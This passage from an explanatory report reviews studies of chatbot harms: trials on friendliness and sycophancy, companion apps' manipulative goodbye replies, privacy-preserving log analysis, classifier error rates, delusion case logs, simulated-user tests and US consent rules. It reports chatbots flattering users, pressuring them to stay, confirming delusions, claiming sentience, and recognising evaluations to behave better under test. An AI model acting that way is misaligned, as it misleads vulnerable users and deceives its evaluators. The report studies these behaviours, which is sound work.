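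Friendliness had almost no effect on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Friendliness changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely. People who talked about their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues also found that people with personal prompts were slightly lonelier. Two quite different trials therefore provide weak evidence that talking to a chatbot daily about one's troubles doesn't help much.

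The two trials had different results on dependence. Personal prompts were associated with less emotional dependence in the ChatGPT trial, but emotional subjects raised reliance by more than 8 points in the UK trial. However, participants in the two trials answered different questions. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could consult it between sessions, which are both natural responses to advice about one's own life.

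There is also some doubt about which quality of the friendly chatbots produced the attachment. In standard tests of the steered model, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, so participants with a positive λ probably got more flattery as well as more warmth.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in a series of experiments published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

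They then recruited 2,405 people in the US for three experiments. In two, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

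| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people already had their own opinions and memories, but one short conversation still lowered willingness to make amends by about 10%. In an additional analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies and 50% after sycophantic ones. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

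Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better, and in the live conversation they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. This helps explain how OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could do well in an A/B test, which would not detect that a user had failed to apologise to someone.

The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, so they cannot show whether fewer people made up with their friends. The "dependence" in the title means that participants said they were willing to use the chatbot again, which is far weaker than the emotional dependence in the ChatGPT trial. The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried one, but found that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

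### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user signs off. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it ignored the goodbye or made the user feel guilty for leaving.

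PolyBuzz's companions did this in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's, the app whose engagement experiments were described earlier, in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies. The abstract's figure of 37% for 1,200 farewells is slightly wrong, because 37% is the average for the 1,000 farewells on the five apps other than Flourish. Across all six apps, the share is 31%.

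To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 paid participants chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. An on-screen message then asked them to say goodbye. Jessie sent one of six scripted replies, assigned at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---:|---:|
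| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint of something more to tell | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleading not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline increase of up to fourteen times is in messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, from 16 seconds to 98. The experiment was also partly artificial, because participants said goodbye when the screen told them to, so they may have had nowhere else to be.

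The questionnaire results are more informative than the timings. People who received the hint stayed out of curiosity. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every manipulative reply, and some people wrote back to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. In three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers sampled, the person said again that they wanted to leave. An app's logs would count all these messages as engagement. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that tested them only on session length might lose users.

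People may also fail to notice that a chatbot is influencing them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot, some versions of which included targeted advertising in their answers. When the advertising was unlabelled, participants found these answers more credible and helpful than ordinary ones. When it was labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, but 49.15% still noticed no advertisements. That percentage matches 29 people out of 59, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points either way. It is fairly safe to conclude that many people overlook a label, but the sample is too small to show whether one label works slightly better than another.

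### Persuasion and the size of consented studies

Some consented studies are large. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on political persuasion with tens of thousands of participants. This is comparable to Chai's published product tests, which used groups of at least 10,000 users, but Meta or OpenAI could assemble far larger groups.

Persuasion is cheap to study this way because most experiments only require people to talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes and answer a question about their opinion before and after. With a fixed budget, a researcher can study many people for a few minutes or fewer people for several weeks. Loneliness and dependence take weeks to develop, so the studies that most need a large sample to detect small changes are also the most expensive to enlarge. The month-long trials are small compared with product tests, but that isn't true of consented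 research in general.

AI persuasion can also have large effects. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-argued debating champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is better evidence of influence than a changed survey answer because it costs the person something.

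Persuading people isn't necessarily manipulating them. A chatbot that changes someone's vote with accurate information and sound reasoning has arguably done them a service. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes the two by measuring tactics separately from their effects, and De Freitas and colleagues' experiment shows why both measures are necessary. Pleading not to be abandoned is surely more manipulative than hinting at something left to say, but it kept people for less than half as long. Counting tactics in transcripts would not have revealed this. Some replies also left people angry, which the researchers would have missed if they had measured only how long people stayed.

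### What consent allows and what it costs

Consent lets researchers ask about beliefs, wellbeing and life away from the product. In the UK trial, a month with the friendlier chatbots raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single session had no clear effect. Engagement measures would not have detected this change, which might one day affect how people vote on AI. Consent can also let researchers connect what people wrote with how they felt. Participants in the ChatGPT trial agreed to share their conversations, which contained more than 300,000 messages, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the conversations to MIT.

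One cost of a consented study is paying participants, which a company running an A/B test doesn't do. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each of the 981 people who completed their study, or $98,100 in total. At the same rate, a two-arm trial with the 1.07 million people per arm needed to detect a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning would pay participants about $214 million.

Payment also changes behaviour. ChatGPT trial participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32, so many were apparently doing little more than the task required. The high completion rate in the UK trial shows that paid participants are reliable, but it doesn't measure how many would have kept using the chatbot unpaid. A product test is clearly better evidence on retention.

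Most of the volunteers came from online platforms where people sign up for paid research. Matching a sample to the census on age, gender and race corrects only for those three characteristics. Someone who signs up for a month of daily conversations may be more curious about AI or have more free time than other people. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison among the people who took part, but the result may not hold for others.

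The most obvious gap in these trials is data on heavy users. In the UK trial, 4% of participants had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support, or about 80 people split across five doses. In the ChatGPT trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had were more likely to show signs of dependence at the end. If such people respond differently from others, these trials could easily miss it.

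Participants also know that they are being studied, unlike users in an A/B test, and this can affect their answers. A person who is asked every Friday whether they feel sad that the conversations are over may start to wonder whether they should feel sad. Researchers can reduce this problem by observing what people do, as Kirk and colleagues did with the optional goodbye.

Researchers aren't allowed to deliberately cause serious harm, either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and the disclosure of sensitive information. Participants in the UK trial had a button to end a conversation and report harm, received educational material every week and learned the purpose of the study at the end. These precautions are sensible, but they make the conditions safer than ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that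 the real-world effects of sycophancy could be much more severe, since commercial models also endorse seriously harmful behaviour. That may be true, but their experiments can't confirm it, because people might also think harder about advice when more is at stake.

Both month-long trials admitted only adults. The evidence on children therefore consists mostly of surveys, like Prinstein's of middle-school pupils, which cannot show what effects the chatbots had. People in crisis are unlikely to volunteer for a month of daily tasks, and the ChatGPT trial excluded anyone who missed three days in a row, as a person in serious difficulty might well do.

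Ethics rules can restrict outside checks too. De Freitas and colleagues published their materials, data and code, but their review board did not let them share the conversations with Jessie. Other researchers can repeat the calculations but cannot read the transcripts to judge which replies were angry.

### Harmful compared with what?

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that experiments like these often cannot show whether chatbots are harmful, because the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would otherwise have done. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people seek out an adviser like that. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague is more likely to complain to a spouse or friend, who may be at least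 as sympathetic as the chatbot. The finding that AI endorses users 49% more often than humans do has a similar weakness, because the humans were mainly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

Tappin gives examples in which the choice of comparison could change the conclusion. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse, and a comparison with human therapists might have given a different result. In another experiment, 15 minutes with GPT-3 left people less lonely than watching YouTube or sitting alone did, but about as lonely as talking to a stranger online did. An evening with friends might have reduced loneliness more than the chatbot did.

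The same question arises under the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that lead people to harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin finds nothing in the Act or its guidelines specifying whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the same AI or with some other source of information. A court could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on which comparison it chose.

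This is right as a warning against headlines, but it is less damaging to the experiments themselves, because Tappin accepts that no comparison is intrinsically more correct than another and that the right one depends on the purpose. When OpenAI had to decide whether to release its flattering update, the alternative for most users was the previous version of ChatGPT. How they would have fared with a sympathetic spouse was irrelevant to that decision. For design decisions, the right comparison is between two versions of a chatbot, which A/B tests already make.

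The comparison has to be realistic, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments are open to criticism on this point. Part of the gap between their two chatbots may come from the critical one making people unusually contrite rather than the sycophantic one making them stubborn. Kirk and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it includes five levels of friendliness, one of them the unsteered model, so researchers can compare any two that a company might be choosing between.

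To learn whether society is better off with chatbots, researchers need to know what chatbots replace, and experiments can partly show this. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, compared chatbots with canvassers, whom a campaign might well use if it had no chatbot. Tappin, also writing in mid-2026, knew of no reliable evidence on that comparison. Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI took a more general approach. Participants who gave up AI went back to whatever it had replaced, so the researchers did not have to guess what that was.

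However, Tappin points out that widespread use of AI can change the alternatives to it, because the friend someone would have called may now be busy with a chatbot. A trial that asks people individually to stop using chatbots cannot undo this. Researchers could partly solve the problem by randomly assigning whole groups, such as university halls of residence, so that friends stop at the same time.

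## What conversation logs show about harm

The month-long trials included few heavy users, probably very few people in crisis, and no children. A company's conversation logs cover all these groups, because everyone who uses the product leaves a record. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found ways to study their logs in bulk without having staff read them, and have published estimates of how often signs of harm appear.

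### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, built a tool called Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give several reasons for keeping people out of the process: users share sensitive matters, the material can distress reviewers, and no team could read millions of messages a day. A language model does the reading instead, in four steps:

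1. The model writes a short description of one feature of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Software deletes any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
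4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details. A final automated check removes any cluster whose summary still contains some.

If someone asks Claude how to tell her manager about a miscarriage, an analyst might see only that 400 conversations involved drafting difficult messages to employers.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. But recognising a topic is much easier than recognising that someone is losing touch with reality, so this result is weak evidence of how well such tools detect harm.

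The team audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in Clio's final summaries. But Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private details from this kind of output. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Such a minimum protects privacy but can hide rare harms. A delusion that appeared in one conversation in 50,000 would appear about 30 times in a sample of 1.5 million, too few to form a cluster visible to an analyst.

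OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab paired the four-week trial with a study of ChatGPT's logs. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what to look for in the logs, rather than letting topics emerge from the data. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which asks a language model one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five of them check for broad signs like loneliness or dependence, and the software runs the more specific ones only if a relevant broad one is positive.

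The team ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The software kept the answers but not the text of the conversations, and it linked the answers to internal account identifiers so the researchers could follow the same people over three months. They compared about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. Emotional signs were generally more common among the heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

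Phang and colleagues also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies. The two groups' answers differed surprisingly little, although heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. The survey was a voluntary pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey could easily have missed many of the heaviest users.

### What the companies found

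In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

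For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates amount to roughly 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with each of the other signs. These groups overlap. OpenAI warned that the figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

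OpenAI also estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in these kinds of conversations. The estimate covers only what the chatbot wrote, and OpenAI did not report whether the people who received the improved replies fared better.

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for a broader kind of harm, disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the team mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. Severe "reality distortion potential", for example, means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information.

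The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The potential for some form of disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

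The cluster summaries illustrate these ratings. In one cluster, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence of a plot. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, so people may dislike the harm only once they notice it.

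These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Still, the pattern matches Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments, in which participants preferred advice that took their side. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This is better than increasing that share, but it offers users little protection.

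### False alarms and rare events

All of these estimates depend on software that makes mistakes, and mistakes matter most when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). It would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
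|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signs present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Signs absent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's precision, the share of flagged conversations that really show the signs, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. An analyst who simply counted the flags would report a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true one. Analysts who know the error rates can correct for them:

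true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If a classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, catches 90% of the cases it looks for, and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, the corrected estimate of how common those cases are is (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.1%. A small error in the false-positive rate can badly distort this estimate. Analysts who thought that rate was 0.9% would get 0.21%, more than double the true figure. Measuring the error rates well enough requires someone to read conversations, which these systems are designed to avoid. That person would have to read many of them, because only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is a missed case.

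OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall in a footnote but gives neither figure for its own detection system. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging the chatbot's replies, not whether users were in trouble. If OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania is simply the share of users flagged, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.07%, because false alarms alone would produce a larger number. A rate of 0.035% is still possible, and would mean that about half of the flagged users showed no signs of either condition.

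Anthropic published more about its errors. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the larger model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is reasonable agreement for such subtle judgements, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a low false-positive rate. Even if the model had raised no false alarms in those 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The 0.076% of conversations rated as having severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screening, so a 1% false-positive rate at that stage could account for all of them.

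That is unlikely, because the cluster summaries describe specific and recognisable behaviour. The screening also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues sensibly warn against treating their rates as precise.

Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the trial, Phang and colleagues' software checked each message separately and flagged the whole conversation if any message triggered a classifier. If the false-positive rate were 1% per message, a conversation with ten messages would have a 10% chance of a false flag, and one with 200 would have an 87% chance. Heavy users would look troubled simply because they write more. The team adjusted for this in a separate analysis, and for ChatGPT's general logs it had the model classify each conversation as a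 whole.

Errors of this kind also reduce the advantage of a very large A/B test. Suppose a company used the classifier from the example to look for a rise in suicidal planning from 0.1% to 0.11%, with one conversation per person. By the rule of thumb for sample size, the test would need about 1.6 million people per arm with perfect detection, but about 22 million with this classifier. That is nearly 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026.

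### Why prevalence is not effect

Even a perfect classifier would show only how common a warning sign is among users. If 0.15% of users write about planning suicide, the chatbot might have made some of that group worse, talked others out of it and had no effect on the rest. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what similar people did without the chatbot, or with a different version of it, and what happened to the users afterwards. Someone who stops writing may have recovered, moved to a competitor or died, and researchers can't tell which from the log.

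People in distress may also seek out chatbots, so distress could cause heavy use as well as result from it. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei on "relational drift", in which people start using a chatbot for work or other tasks and gradually move on to personal matters. A log might show someone becoming more upset over three months, but it would not show whether the chatbot or a divorce was responsible.

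The OpenAI–MIT project shows that logs can mislead about whether voice makes people more dependent. In almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, people assigned to voice ended up slightly less dependent than those assigned to text, though the evidence for that difference is weak. The most likely explanation for the pattern in the logs is that people choose to speak when they have something personal to say.

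A similar problem affects OpenAI's first report on teenagers, released in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its precautions work, but many conversations end within five minutes anyway, and a reminder late in a long session will often come just before a natural stopping point. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group of users. The report also says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but a psychologist would want to follow the few who chat for hours.

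Sharma and colleagues searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The team considers these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret sending a message have little reason to tell the chatbot. But false alarms could also make the figures too high, and the team had only a handful of real examples for checking the classifiers that flagged these conversations.

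The study also found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New Claude models had come out shortly before the rise, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed. As chatbots make fewer basic errors, fewer users may press thumbs-down over broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

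News coverage doesn't always keep these distinctions. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* said that one conversation in 1,300 "led to" reality distortion, although that figure measures the potential for distortion. The article explains further down that the research did not confirm harm.

### Logs and records from outside the companies

Researchers can also ask users for their transcripts or use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that people used chatbots differently there. Coding was common everywhere, but WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS had more conversations that tested what the model could or would do. Researchers could therefore learn little about people who use Claude or ChatGPT from a rate of harm calculated from either collection.

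Chat logs collected from people who say a chatbot harmed them are a skewed sample, because nearly every case is serious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The study excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

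A language model labelled every message using 28 categories. On a sample of 560 messages, its agreement with human labellers was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots flattered or agreed too readily in more than 80% of theirs and claimed to be sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases.

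These logs show in detail what a chatbot can write to someone who is becoming deluded, which the companies' summaries mostly do not. But they include no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If ordinary conversations contained nearly as much flattery, the 80% figure would be weak evidence about what causes delusions. Messages expressing romantic interest tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation, possibly because romance keeps people talking or because the most attached people talk longest.

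Other researchers have collected written accounts instead of logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which the researchers judged to involve delusions. The reports came from people who chose to report a harm, so that share can't be applied to users in general. Lawsuits sometimes reveal further records. According to court filings cited by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as sixteen-year-old Adam Raine did.

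Medical records can supply some of what logs leave out, such as patients' histories and diagnoses. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US found 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI. They judged that a chatbot had worsened the condition of 28, or 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. In 18 of these cases the chatbot had mainly reinforced ideas that were already distorted, and in three it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. The true number is probably higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient brings it up. Their notes also contain much less of what the chatbot wrote than a log does.

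### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can reuse a small collection of logs to test other chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 of the people who had shared their logs. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply and had another model judge that reply. Then they returned to the original transcript and did the same at the user's next message.

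The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the replies tested. The researchers had picked the excerpts because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so comparing newer models with that rate would exaggerate their improvement. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, had a rate of 15.6%, which is a large improvement even by this fairer comparison.

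When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that uses only short conversations would miss this increase. The team could not publish the histories for others to check because removing every identifying detail from such long records isn't feasible.

Replaying a logged conversation with a different chatbot cannot show how a better reply would have changed it, because the user's next message is always the one they wrote to the original chatbot. A user who might have calmed down after a sensible answer carries on as before.

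### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. Researchers can also test two versions of a chatbot with the same simulated user before either is released, so no real person is hurt if one version encourages suicide. OpenAI uses such tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

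That figure applies to real conversations only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones. Researchers could check this by giving the simulator the first half of a real conversation, having it write the user's next few messages, and comparing these with what the person wrote. They would need to check long conversations in particular, because if each simulated message is slightly more reasonable than a real one, a simulated user could be calm after 200 messages when a real one would be in crisis. The real conversations would also have to come from people in distress similar to that of the simulated users.

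The chatbot may also behave differently in a test. The Center for Humane Technology points out that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and can change their behaviour to do better. A score of 99% could partly reflect good behaviour that ordinary users never see. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem because the chatbot wrote its replies outside any test. Replays avoid only part of it, because the user's words are real but the chatbot's new reply still comes from an evaluation.

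Test accounts run by people can have problems too. On the day OpenAI published its figures on teenagers, Common Sense Media released tests of ChatGPT's teenage version using more than a dozen made-up accounts. Geo News reports that alerts to parents often came late or not at all when these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the testing might have happened before the alerts became active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle this by reporting from its own logs how many parents of real teenagers received an alert after such a conversation, and how long the alerts took to arrive.

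## Consent: what the rules require and what people accept

If OpenAI tested its break reminder by withholding it from a random group of teenagers, no US federal research rule would require it to ask an ethics review board first. A psychologist who ran the same comparison with a federal grant would normally need a board's approval and the agreement of the teenagers and their parents. The teenagers would face the same risk either way, but the rules depend on who pays for the test and what it is for.

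### What the Common Rule covers

The main US rules on research with people are called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the first version dates from 1991 and the current one from a major revision in 2017. Researchers have had to follow the current version since January 2019. The US Department of Health and Human Services published a copy of the full text as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

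The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that hold beyond the case studied. A company testing whether a warmer tone raises retention in its own app can call the test a business decision, but testing whether warm chatbots in general make people lonely would be research. The distinction is not always clear, and Chai's and Meta's published experiments are at least partly research.

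The rule rarely applies to companies, because it covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company that funds its own study usually doesn't have to follow the rule, even if it publishes the results. The main exception is a test of a product that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, such as a medical device, because the agency has its own rules on consent and review.

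| Test of a warmer tone | Does the Common Rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A company test to decide on a release | No |
| A company-funded test that the company publishes | No |
| A university study with a federal grant | Yes, unless an exemption fits |
| A university study without federal money | Only if the university chooses to apply it or state law does |
| A university analysis of existing company data that cannot readily identify anyone | No |

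State law can extend the federal standards to more research. Maryland, for example, applies them to research with people regardless of who funds it. But a law that uses the federal definition of research doesn't cover a test that a company runs only to make a product decision.

Universities can also choose to apply the Common Rule to studies without federal funding, by ticking a box when they promise the government to follow the rule. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) describes a federal plan, announced in June 2025, to remove the box. The responsible office had not followed up by January 2026, after losing its director and other staff. A group of mostly former federal advisers was drafting a lighter review procedure for low-risk studies outside the rule, but still wanted a full board to review anything riskier. Molly Klote, who used to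 direct the federal office, welcomed the idea but warned that the lighter review must not become automatic approval.

### Exemptions and waivers

Even federally funded researchers do not always need full review. The Common Rule exempts many surveys and interviews, as well as what it calls benign behavioural interventions. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the participants must be adults who agree beforehand. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on human research, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that such studies are exempt because review adds little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed to take part.

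A ten-minute conversation with a flattering chatbot might qualify for the exemption, but a month with one probably would not. Researchers can use the exemption even if they deceive participants about the study's purpose, as long as participants agree in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

A review board can also waive consent altogether if a study meets these conditions:

- It poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the level of risk people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
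- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- Any identifiable data it uses has to be in identifiable form.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants will learn more about the study afterwards, where appropriate.

A board might accept that a slightly warmer chatbot poses minimal risk, since people already use chatbots of every tone. Researchers would find it harder to show that the study needs a waiver of consent, because Kirk and colleagues ran a similar one with consent. The case for a waiver is stronger when the harm is rare, such as a small rise in suicidal planning, because detecting it would take too many paid volunteers. But the protocol would then have to name that harm, and a board might well decide that the risk is not minimal and refuse the waiver.

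The consent rules are looser for monitoring than for experiments. The Common Rule does not count public health surveillance as research, and its examples of surveillance include watching for a rise in injuries from consumer products. If a public health authority ordered chatbot companies to count signs of crisis among users, the rule would not require the users' consent. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots would probably go beyond surveillance.

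The rule also lets researchers analyse existing records without consent if they cannot readily identify the people in them. This could cover conversation logs with the names removed. However, the Congressional Research Service notes concern that AI is making it easier to re-identify people. Chat logs seem particularly exposed, because someone who describes a divorce, an illness and a workplace dispute may be recognisable without a name.

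### What terms of service add

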